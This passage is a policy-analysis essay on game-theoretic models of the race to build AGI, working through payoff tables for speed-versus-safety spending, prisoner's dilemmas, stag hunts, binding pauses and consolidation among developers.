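Polborn reaches a different conclusion in a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which drops the assumption that firms lose nothing by showing restraint. In this model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom.

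A simpler race than the one in the working paper shows how this can happen. Suppose n firms share one unit of resources equally. Each firm spends y on speed and z on safety, and its chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed. If it wins, its AI is safe with probability √z. Each firm regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster (e = 1), so it maximises its chance of winning multiplied by √z.

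1. Moving a small amount δ from safety to speed raises the firm's chance of winning by a proportion δ(n − 1)/(ny).
2. The same move lowers the safety of its AI by a proportion δ/(2z).
3. In equilibrium the two proportions are equal, so z/y = n/(2n − 2).
4. Since y and z add up to 1/n, z is 1/(3n − 2), and the winner's AI is safe with probability **1/√(3n − 2)**.

The last column below gives the expected value of reaching AGI if a safe win is worth 30 and a disaster −10.

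| Firms | Share spent on speed | Probability of disaster | Value of reaching AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 5 | 62% | 72% | 1.1 |
| 6 | 63% | 75% | 0 |
| 10 | 64% | 81% | −2.4 |

Most of the extra danger comes from splitting the safety budget among more firms. If five firms each spent half their money on safety, as two firms do, the risk would still be 68%. The other 4 points come from firms moving money from safety to speed. Sharing safety research could therefore remove much of the extra danger without reducing the number of firms.

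Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI only when the number of competitors is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. The critical number is six in the stripped-down race, but it depends on the payoffs chosen. With ten firms, a firm can expect −2.4 if it wins and −10 if a rival wins, so it still races.

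Dziuda points out in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it stayed out of the race. The authors think this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while building it as fast as they can. The shared risk also gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety.

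*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning in a model of when to deploy AGI. Every player suffers the same harm from a catastrophe whoever deploys first, so the harm cancels out of each player's decision, and even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. It cancels out completely only if a player's own decision does not change the danger. In Polborn's 2025 model, a developer that goes beyond the others increases the danger it faces, so its fear of catastrophe holds it back.

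### What could make a crowded race safer?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, as can resource limits, commitments and cautious public entry.

Limits on resources, such as computing power, can backfire. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In an industry below the critical size, it also makes doom less likely, because firms put some of the extra into safety, but above that size it makes doom more likely. Both effects probably arise because rivals with more resources bring AGI closer. When firms expect to gain from AGI, its earlier arrival means the time lost to safety work matters less to them, whereas if they expect to suffer from it, their prospects worsen and winning matters more. A cap on computing power might therefore help in a crowded industry and do harm in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting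 the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Commitment works because firms respond to one another's speed. If one firm convinces the others that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The effect is small in the stripped-down race. If one of two firms commits to spending 12% less on speed, the other's best response is to cut its own spending on speed by about 3%, and the probability of disaster falls from 50% to 48%. If a safe win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.251 for the firm that made the commitment and to 0.266 for its rival. A 40% cut would lower the first firm's payoff to 0.238. A firm can therefore gain by committing to a small cut, but its rival gains more, so each would prefer the other to commit first.

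A government project that put safety before speed could also help, according to UChicago Harris, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful. This seems to require firms to accept losing to it. A firm that races because it distrusts its rivals has less reason to hurry if a careful public laboratory may win instead. But the firms in the stripped-down race hate losing to anyone, so they would treat the public project as one more competitor and speed up.

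### Paying laggards with discoveries

A leader can also reduce the number of competitors by giving its rivals a reason to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. Progress comes at unpredictable times, knowledge accumulates, and each side can revise its decisions during the race.

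Paying the laggard in money would be simpler, but neither side could trust the arrangement. If the leader paid everything upfront, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to be a threat. The laggard expects this, so it refuses the deal.

Sharing discoveries solves the problem by keeping the laggard close. Take the logistic function from earlier, with k at 0.1 per week and a lead of twelve weeks. The laggard has a 23% chance of winning. If it stops for a year with nothing but money to show for it, the lead grows to 64 weeks and its chance drops to 0.2%, so it can no longer threaten to rejoin the race. If the leader's discoveries keep the gap at twelve weeks, the threat is as strong as before, and the leader has a reason to keep its word. (The draft does not use these numbers.)

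Whether the leader and a laggard can reach a bargain depends on the gap between them. If small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out when it is far enough behind. If small advances are valuable and the prize for transformative AI is large, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to bargain. In some conditions, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up.

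Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can hold even if one side can't fully observe whether the other is complying. The laggard's threat to return to the race enforces the deal without a court or inspector. Cheating is also less rewarding for the leader, because it can't turn a hidden discovery into a product without revealing it. This protects the laggard well against a leader that wants commercial profit, but less against one that keeps a breakthrough secret in order to reach transformative AI first. The bargain may still fail if the parties can't observe each other at all.

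Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nine of the roughly 40 countries that could have built the bomb have done so. In the draft, they credit civilian assistance with helping to persuade Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons, but they acknowledge that alliances also played a part and that critics blame the assistance for spreading weapons technology. The treaty is a weak precedent for deals without verification because the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects nuclear sites.

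Sharing also improves safety because the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested and needn't repeat the leader's mistakes. But AI may be harder to divide than nuclear technology, because the research behind useful products may also lead towards transformative AI. If it does, the technology that the leader shares to persuade its rival to leave the race also helps the rival keep competing.

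### Fewer developers and more concentrated power

The case for fewer developers is strongest if safety takes a lot of resources and only the winner's AI is dangerous. It is weaker if every developer's AI is dangerous and all share the same hidden threshold, as in Polborn's 2025 model. Real developers do use scarce staff and computing power for safety, which strengthens the case for fewer developers, but their systems can do harm even if they lose the race.

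Even where consolidation does reduce the risk of disaster, these models leave out some of its drawbacks. They include the chance of catastrophe and the developers' own payoffs, but not the effects on everyone else when one or two organisations control a technology this powerful. To estimate roughly how much that could matter, we can assign a value of 100 to a safe future with five developers and 0 to a catastrophe, then calculate how much worse a safe future with only two developers could be before the merger stopped being worthwhile.

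When μ and e are both 1 and capabilities are public, merging five teams into two cuts the risk from 83% to 67%. This doubles the chance of survival, so the merger is worthwhile unless concentrated power destroys at least half the value of a safe future. When μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk falls from 22% to 10%, and losing about 14% of that value is enough to cancel the benefit. If capabilities are private in the second case, the merger raises the risk, so it has no safety benefit to offset the concentration of power. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous should therefore accept much more concentration than someone who thinks the danger is moderate.

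Concentration can also make the race more dangerous. A company that loses a race among five developers may still have customers, and a country may still have some influence, but the loser of a race between two could have neither, which increases enmity. In the 2013 model without information, the risk depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n), so five teams with e at 0.4 are as dangerous as two teams with e at 1. A merger that raised the stakes this much would concentrate power without reducing the danger, which would stay at 50%.

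How developers merge therefore matters as well as how many remain. If the governments or companies that gave up their own projects keep a share of control and profits, they have less to fear from the joint project's success. A merger that removes them without giving them a share gives those left outside more reason to race.

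## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think nobody can stop the AI race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all developers would prefer a general halt but each does better by carrying on. Whether they are right depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe is, and on what a developer expects its rival to do if it holds back. The simplest models have two equal players who each choose once and can't make a binding agreement. Extra players or a clear leader would complicate the results.

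### If both sides will build it anyway

In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or accelerate at the expense of safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a probability x of coming first, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c when AGI arrives, where c includes misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

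The last two columns below use A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3.

| Choices | Expected payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |
| Careful alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |

A country has to consider two cases:

1. If its rival is careful, accelerating raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings the cost c. Accelerating pays only if **(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**.
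2. If its rival accelerates, the country will pay c whatever it does. Accelerating raises its chance of coming first from x to 0.5, which is again worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and costs nothing more. Accelerating always pays.

The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With these numbers the threshold is c = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so at c = 1 each country accelerates whatever the other does, while at c = 3 each prefers to be careful if the other is.

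Governments can turn a race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without changing how dangerous AGI is. If c is 1, this would happen if the country that comes second could expect a payoff of more than 5 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner had promised to share the technology. Making acceleration less effective would also help, since it would bring x closer to one half.

Crossing the line may not achieve much, however. In a stag hunt, a country should be careful only if it is confident enough that its rival will be careful too. The payoffs in the table imply that this confidence must exceed

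(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

This formula is not in the RAND report. At c = 2, a country needs to be 80% confident that the other will hold back. At c = 3 it needs to be 53% confident, and at c = 16 only 10%. In a prisoner's dilemma the formula gives more than 100%, so no amount of confidence is enough. A race just on the stag-hunt side of the line is almost as hard to stop, because each country must be nearly certain that the other will hold back.

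Each country must also believe that the other sees a stag hunt. If one government estimates c at 3 but thinks the other estimates it at 1, it will expect the other to accelerate and will do the same. Abraham and colleagues therefore say that cooperation requires a shared assessment of the risks and a way to verify what each side is doing.

The model produces only these two games because of how it treats c. In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues consider chicken and a game in which mutual caution is the only equilibrium, but they find that both need implausible inputs, such as a careful country being more likely to win. Two small changes to the cost would produce these games without such inputs:

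- **A second accelerating country adds to the danger.** If the cost is 1 when one country accelerates and 3 when both do, the game is chicken. Accelerating alone still brings 6.6, against 6 for mutual caution, but a country whose rival is accelerating now gets 3.4 by staying careful and 3 by joining in.
- **The cost arises only if the winner accelerated.** A careful country's 30% chance of coming first is then also a 30% chance of avoiding the cost. The race is a prisoner's dilemma for c below 2.3, a stag hunt between 2.3 and 5.3, and Harmony above that.

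Abraham and colleagues mention the first of these changes as a possible extension. The second seems at least as reasonable as the original assumption if most of the danger comes from the first AGI.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, assumes a prisoner's dilemma instead of examining when one arises. It models the United States and China in a single-shot game in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. This shows how bad the outcome could be if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but it does not show whether the race is one.

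### If both sides could build nothing

In the RAND model, restraint means building AGI carefully. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher writing as Ikaxas, instead considers an agreement not to build superintelligence at all. It responds to commentators such as Hunter Ash, who wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

Ikaxas distinguishes two things that people call a nuclear arms race, building the weapons and using them. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma. If an arsenal costs 1 and lets its owner take 2 from an unarmed rival, a state gets 1 by arming alone, 0 if neither side arms, −1 if both do and −2 if only the rival does. Using them is a stag hunt, because the other side can retaliate and neither side wants to strike unless it expects the other to. For example, a state might get −2 if it strikes first,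 −5 if it is struck first and −4 if both strike. Ikaxas argues that building superintelligence is more like using nuclear weapons than building them, since a developer that goes ahead may destroy itself too.

In terms of V, L, D and the catastrophe probability p, the payoffs are:

- **Both restrain:** 0
- **Race alone:** (1 − p)V − pD
- **Both race:** (1 − p)(V + L)/2 − pD
- **Restrain alone:** (1 − p)L − pD

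The post sets L at −V, so losing is as bad as winning is good. If both developers race, each has a 50% chance of winning. Only the winner's AI matters, because it defeats any later rival or prevents one from being built.

If the rival races, a developer that joins in gains (1 − p)(V − L)/2, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. It therefore races. If the rival restrains itself, racing alone brings (1 − p)V − pD and restraint brings 0. Restraint is better if pD > (1 − p)V, which gives the threshold

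**p\* = V/(V + D).**

Below p\* the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt.

| How bad catastrophe is, compared with how good winning is | Threshold p\* |
|---|---|
| Equally bad (D = V) | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

Ash suggested that an agreement would need a probability of doom well above 50%. By this formula, that is true only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Ikaxas considers a D-to-V ratio of 9 conservative, since catastrophe would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. But a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between life and death, which would put V much closer to D. Whether real developers are above the threshold therefore depends on their values as well as their estimates of p.

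The relevant p is also a developer's estimate for its own AI, because the threshold compares racing alone with a mutual halt. Suppose a developer thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, which puts the threshold at 10%. If it thinks its own AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 50% chance, it would still break a halt that its rival was keeping. Two developers who each believe this could be in a prisoner's dilemma even though both think AI is very dangerous.

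### Why the fear of losing doesn't move the threshold

L doesn't appear in the formula for p\* because a developer can lose the race only if its rival races, and in that case it already wants to race. Making a Chinese victory worse for the United States therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma in this model.

The RAND model gives a different answer because two careful countries are still competing. Each has a 50% chance of coming second and can reduce that chance by accelerating. Lowering B, the value of second place, from 2 to 1 therefore raises the dividing line from 1.6 to 1.8, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. So the fear of a rival's victory can undermine an agreement to build AI carefully, even when it gives neither side a reason to break an agreement to build nothing.

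It still makes a halt more fragile. The table below keeps V at 10 and D at 30, so p\* is 25% throughout. For a p of 50%, the last column shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. These figures are calculated from the payoffs above and don't come from the post.

| Value of a rival's safe win (L) | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Confidence needed at p = 50% |
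|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | p below 20% | 20% to 25% | above 25% | 11% |
| 0 | p below 14% | 14% to 25% | above 25% | 20% |
| −10 | never | below 25% | above 25% | 33% |
| −100 | never | below 25% | above 25% | 73% |

To stop, a developer needs confidence above h/(h + k) that its rival will stop too. Here h is what it loses by stopping while its rival races, (1 − p)(V − L)/2, and k is what it loses by racing alone instead of joining a mutual halt, pD − (1 − p)V. As L falls, h grows and k stays the same, so the developer needs more confidence. A developer that dreads its rival's victory may therefore refuse to stop, even though it would honour a halt if it were sure its rival would too.

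The table also shows when deadlock appears. Both developers prefer racing to a mutual halt if (1 − p)(V + L)/2 > pD, or

p < (V + L)/(V + L + 2D).

This is possible only if V + L is positive, meaning that the harm from losing is smaller than the benefit from winning. Two companies that would both prosper from safe AI, whoever built it, might be in this position if they thought the danger was small.

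The game becomes Harmony only when catastrophe is certain (p = 100%), because the model assumes that only the winner's AI matters. At that point, a developer whose rival is racing neither gains nor loses by joining in. The result changes if two racing developers both switch on their AIs and each AI has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. With V = 10, L = −10 and D = 30, the game is then a prisoner's dilemma below 25%, a stag hunt between 25% and 33%, and Harmony above 33%. Joining a race now adds a second source of danger, which outweighs the chance of winning once p exceeds 33%.

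Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so watching developers race doesn't show which game they are in. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) anticipates the objection that developers are obviously racing and say so themselves. She responds that going fast may not be good for them, even from a selfish point of view.

### If the rival will build it whatever you do

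Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an agreement to hold back would be unstable because "breakout", a sudden dash for superintelligence, would be too tempting. He expects superintelligence to be decisive in war, and writes that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024).

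Breakout could tempt a state in two ways, with different effects in the model. Suppose p is 20%, and V = 10, L = −10 and D = 90, which puts the threshold at 10%.

- **The state wants dominance.** If dominance is worth 40 to it instead of 10, the threshold rises to 31%. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the state would break an agreement even if it fully trusted its rival.
- **The state fears being dominated.** If a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, L falls to −90. The threshold stays at 10%, but the confidence the state needs in its rival rises from 44% to 80%.

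American advocates of racing usually say they want to prevent Chinese dominance, which is the second motive. If governments share this motive, Aschenbrenner's objection does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma. It does mean that a treaty would fail unless each side were about 80% sure that the other would comply, which is a lot of confidence to have in a military rival.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, goes further. He concludes that developers would deploy a dangerous AGI even if they expected to be worse off than if nobody had built it. In his model, the first player to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Suppose the follower gets none of the prize (L = 0) and deployment costs an amount I. Then

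- the leader gets (1 − p)V − pD − I,
- the follower gets −pD.

The expected damage, pD, cancels out, so leading is better if V > I/(1 − p), however large D is. But deployment is better than nobody having AGI only if V > (I + pD)/(1 − p). Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

With p = 0.5, D = 30 and I = 1, the region runs from V = 2 to V = 32. At V = 10 a leader expects −11, but a follower expects −15, so each player wants to deploy first. If D rises to 300, the bottom of the region stays at 2 and the top moves to 302. A worse catastrophe thus adds to the cases in which deployment is harmful without discouraging anyone from deploying. (In his formal proof that the region exists, Tan gives a minimum size for D that doesn't follow from his payoffs. When the winner takes everything, they imply that the region exists for any D above zero, so long as there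 is some risk.)

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. A state would suffer retaliation only if it struck first, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to start one.

The incentive to deploy is even stronger if each developer thinks it is safer than its rival. If a developer puts its own chance of causing a catastrophe at 30% and its rival's at 50%, and the damage D from a catastrophe is 30, leading reduces the expected damage by 0.2 × 30 = 6. Tan calls this reduction the "saviour premium". In this example it is larger than the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing to it. The premium grows with D, so the developers most afraid of a catastrophe could have the strongest incentive to deploy first.

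### Why the models disagree

With the values in the example above (p = 0.5, V = 10, L = 0, D = 30), the LessWrong model gives a stag hunt in which a developer should hold back if it is more than 20% confident that its rival will too. In Tan's model, both players try to deploy first. Both models include a shared catastrophe, so that can't explain why their results differ.

The LessWrong model and Tan's model differ over what happens if a developer waits. In the LessWrong model, its rival may wait too, and then nobody builds anything. In Tan's model, a player that doesn't lead must follow, so its rival is certain to deploy. Tan explains his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues in much the same way. He writes that their model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas his covers a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

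We can connect the two by letting w be the probability that the rival will deploy if the developer waits. Waiting then brings −wpD instead of −pD, and deploying first is better only if

w > [pD + I − (1 − p)V] / (pD).

| Loss in a catastrophe (D) | How likely the rival must be to deploy before going first is better |
|---|---|
| 30 | 73% |
| 300 | 97.3% |
| 3,000 | 99.7% |

Tan's claim that the size of the disaster makes no difference is much less robust than his algebra suggests. The damage cancels out completely only if a developer is certain that its rival will deploy (w = 100%). If there is any doubt, a sufficiently bad catastrophe deters deployment. At D = 300, a developer should wait if it sees even a 3% chance that its rival would also wait. (This calculation is not in Tan's paper. It uses his payoffs with p = 0.5, V = 10 and I = 1.)

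This also weakens two of his conclusions about policy. He expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in a stag hunt, a pause can work without changing the payoffs, by making each side more confident in the other, which here means lowering w. He also predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow the race, because it would raise D without changing the advantage of going first. That may be true if each side blames the other's carelessness. But if the accident frightened both governments, and each could see that the other was frightened, w might fall a lot.

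Tan's model is more convincing for the last weeks of a race. A rival with a finished system and a strong reason to use it may be almost certain to deploy, and a developer that must decide within days has little chance to negotiate. Tan accepts that the pressure is lower earlier in the race. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from deployment, the leader could stop worrying about being overtaken and weigh the full risk of catastrophe. Later, the same monitoring could cause panic, because a laggard that saw the leader about to finish might deploy an unsafe system first.

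Tan's remedies change the payoffs directly. A planner who counted the damage to both players would deploy only if V were above (I + 2pD)/(1 − p), which is 62 in the example with D at 30. A leader would be equally cautious if it had to put up collateral of 2D and would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though a smaller sum would still help. Sharing the prize would also make the leader this cautious if the follower received about 48% of it in the example, and an equal split would remove the advantage of going first. This is a more extreme form of the RAND result about raising B.

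### Do the reasons for racing count against it?

Katzke and Futerman accept the two main assumptions of the case for racing but argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. One is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are reasonably rational, care most about their own survival and understand what ASI could do. A government that didn't believe these things would have much less reason to race.

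If they are true, however, a state has to get past three dangers to benefit from winning:

1. **War.** A nuclear-armed rival that saw decisive defeat coming might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. A state could avoid this only if its rivals didn't grasp what ASI meant, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they might win themselves. The first would remove the reason to race, and the second is unlikely for a project of this size. The third means a very close race, with no time to spare for safety. Espionage doesn't offer a way out, because if rivals can steal the technology, the lead disappears.
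2. **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the state that built it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage before others caught up, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it.
3. **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the ASI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A project meant to protect American democracy from Chinese authoritarianism could therefore end democracy at home, especially if the government had built the system quickly and in secret.

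Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table fits their description only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification would be enough to justify restraint.

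That figure looks too low given the paper's assumptions. The paper says that a state concerned with survival would treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, like human extinction. If a state sees the two as equally bad and doesn't value victory in itself, then V is 0, L is −D, and the threshold p\* is zero, so any risk makes the race a stag hunt, as the paper argues. But the same assumption makes it very dangerous to be the only one who stops. The confidence the state needs in its rival is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 82% if a winner has a 10% chance of ruin and 33% if the chance is 50%. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

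The three dangers support the argument that verification could be far from perfect, because their risks accumulate. If each independently had a 20% chance of ruining the winner, the total risk would be 49%, and a state would need 34% confidence. The argument therefore depends on racing being very dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example of a state that would rationally build ASI. In it, the United States thinks that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement would only have to bring the chance of China building ASI below 10% to reverse the decision.

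War is probably the least certain of the three dangers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that a race would be extremely dangerous, but they doubt that a state would readily start a preventive war over AI, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving explosively. They say China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the chance that China would build it whatever the United States did is lower than many American advocates of racing assume, and an American sprint could raise that chance.

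Someone who wants to race can avoid this argument by dropping the assumption of a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from ASI. In that case, coming second would be survivable, and a rival would have less reason to start a war. The prize would be smaller, but slower progress would also leave more time to make the technology safe. If p fell faster than V, the race could drop back below the threshold and become a prisoner's dilemma over an ordinary lead in technology. Katzke and Futerman do not object to seeking such a lead, which they say need not involve a race to ASI.

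## What does a binding pause change in each developer's expected utility?

In the games above, a developer that had promised to stop could still change its mind. No signatory can break a binding pause agreement, so a developer no longer has to consider whether it would gain by building while the others hold back. It only has to consider whether a race among everyone is better than no race at all.

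Suppose n identical developers face the same catastrophe probability p, whoever wins. Three values matter to each of them:

- **All race:** (1 − p)(V + (n − 1)L)/n − pD
- **All pause:** 0
- **One builds while the rest pause:** (1 − p)V − pD for the builder

Let V = 1, L = 0 and D = 9, so that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a rival's safe win is worth no more than a pause. The table shows what a developer can expect from racing. A pause is worth 0 in every row. (This calculation extends the two-developer payoffs in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* and comes from no published model.)

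| Catastrophe probability | 2 race | 5 race | 10 race | One builds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 3% | 0.22 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.03 | −0.26 | −0.36 | 0.50 |
| 8% | −0.26 | −0.54 | −0.63 | 0.20 |
| 12% | −0.64 | −0.90 | −0.99 | −0.20 |

With five developers and p at 5%, each expects a utility of −0.26 from a race, so all five would sign a binding pause. But if the pause weren't binding, each could expect 0.50 from breaking it while the others kept to it, and all five would race again.

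### Three ranges of risk

A race among n developers is worse for each of them than a binding pause once p exceeds

**(V + (n − 1)L) / (V + (n − 1)L + nD)**.

A developer gains in expectation from building alone until p reaches V/(V + D), the threshold from the two-player game. These two limits divide the possible levels of risk into three ranges.

| Developers | No agreement wanted | All want one, but it must bind | Assurance is enough |
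|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | p below 5.3% | 5.3% to 10% | above 10% |
| 5 | p below 2.2% | 2.2% to 10% | above 10% |
| 10 | p below 1.1% | 1.1% to 10% | above 10% |

From left to right, these are deadlock, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. A binding agreement would work in the stag hunt too, but so would good information about the other developers.

The middle range widens as more developers join because only one can win the prize, but all of them suffer the harm. A race among five developers ends either with one winner, who gains 1, or with all five losing 9 each. The lower limit of the range therefore falls as n grows. The upper limit stays at 10% because a developer that breaks a pause on its own considers only its own gain of 1 and its own loss of 9, however many others there are.

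The range widens much less if losing safely is still worth something. With L at 0.5, the lower limit is 7.7% for two developers and 5.8% for ten.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of developers at which they all want a binding pause. With L at 0, there must be more than (1 − p)V/(pD) of them, which means three or more at a risk of 5% and six or more at 2%. This threshold resembles the critical market size in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The calculation here leaves out the extra danger that more firms bring in their model, so it probably understates how quickly a pause becomes attractive as the number of developers grows.

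The same ranges appear if firms earn profits throughout the race instead of competing for a single prize. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and a rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Combine this with the assumption in *Racing to Ruin* that danger arises only while somebody is developing. A firm that advances alone gains if α is higher than the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster threatens per year. If n firms advance together, each one's profits grow at only α − (n − 1)β, and racing beats stopping only if that is higher than the hazard. With α at 30% a year and β at 5%, an agreement must bind when the hazard is between 25% and 30% for two firms, and between 10% and 30% for five. (Neither paper makes this calculation, and both work mainly with two firms.)

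Developers' statements leave it unclear which range they think they are in. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* takes these answers as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. If sincere, the answers rule out the lowest range, but they don't separate the other two, because someone who would cheat on a pause could give the same answer.

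### If a lone builder is safer than a crowd

So far p has been the same whether one developer builds or ten do. If competition makes developers careless, a developer building alone faces less danger than one in a race, so breaking a pause becomes more tempting.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example with two countries. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they split equally unless only one of them advances. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

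- **Both pause:** 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- **Both race:** 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- **Advance alone:** 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- **Pause alone:** 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is the middle range again, since each country gains 1.5 from a binding pause and would gain another 0.7 by breaking a non-binding one. With his other numbers unchanged, assurance would be enough only if the risk to a country that advanced alone were above 34%. A government could therefore be right that a race is very dangerous and still be tempted to advance alone.

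Each country gains 1.5 from the pause, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk and 0.6 from not having to pay for the race. The two countries get equal shares of control whether both race or both pause, so they would benefit from a binding pause even if racing added no danger.

### If one developer stays outside

Even if every signatory complies, an agreement can leave them worse off than a race if another developer keeps building. If four of five developers sign and the fifth builds, the four give up their chance of winning but face the same danger as before. At p = 5%, each signatory's expected utility is −0.05 × 9 = −0.45, compared with −0.26 if all five had raced.

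| Developers outside the agreement | Each signatory | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.13 |
| 4 | −0.45 | −0.21 |
| 5 | – | −0.26 |

The number of developers a pause covers matters as much as whether it is binding. If only four of five developers sign, those four are worse off than with no agreement. Staying out is most valuable when all the others sign, so a developer that expects the other four to sign anyway has a strong incentive to refuse.

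A treaty that takes effect only once all five have signed solves both problems. If one developer refuses, all five race, which is worth −0.26 to the one that refused, instead of it developing alone while the others pause. Signing is safe because it commits a developer to nothing until the other four have signed. Gan's two-country agreement works similarly, since both countries go back to racing if the follower refuses the leader's terms.

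A partial pause works better if the outsider becomes more careful once its rivals have stopped. The four signatories would prefer it to a race with a 5% probability of catastrophe only if the outsider's AI had a catastrophe probability below 2.9%. That is possible, since a developer with no competitors has little reason to cut safety, but the outsider would have to believe that the others can't resume development.

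Some published arguments for racing assume a pause that doesn't bind everyone. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a 2024 LessWrong post, reports simulations in which racing came out ahead of an American pause that left China free to continue. The same analysis favours campaigning for a joint international project if the campaign has at least a 20% chance of success. The corresponding threshold for one of five developers at p = 5% is 42%, assuming the developer stays out of the race while it campaigns and somebody else builds if the campaign fails.

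### What "pause" can mean

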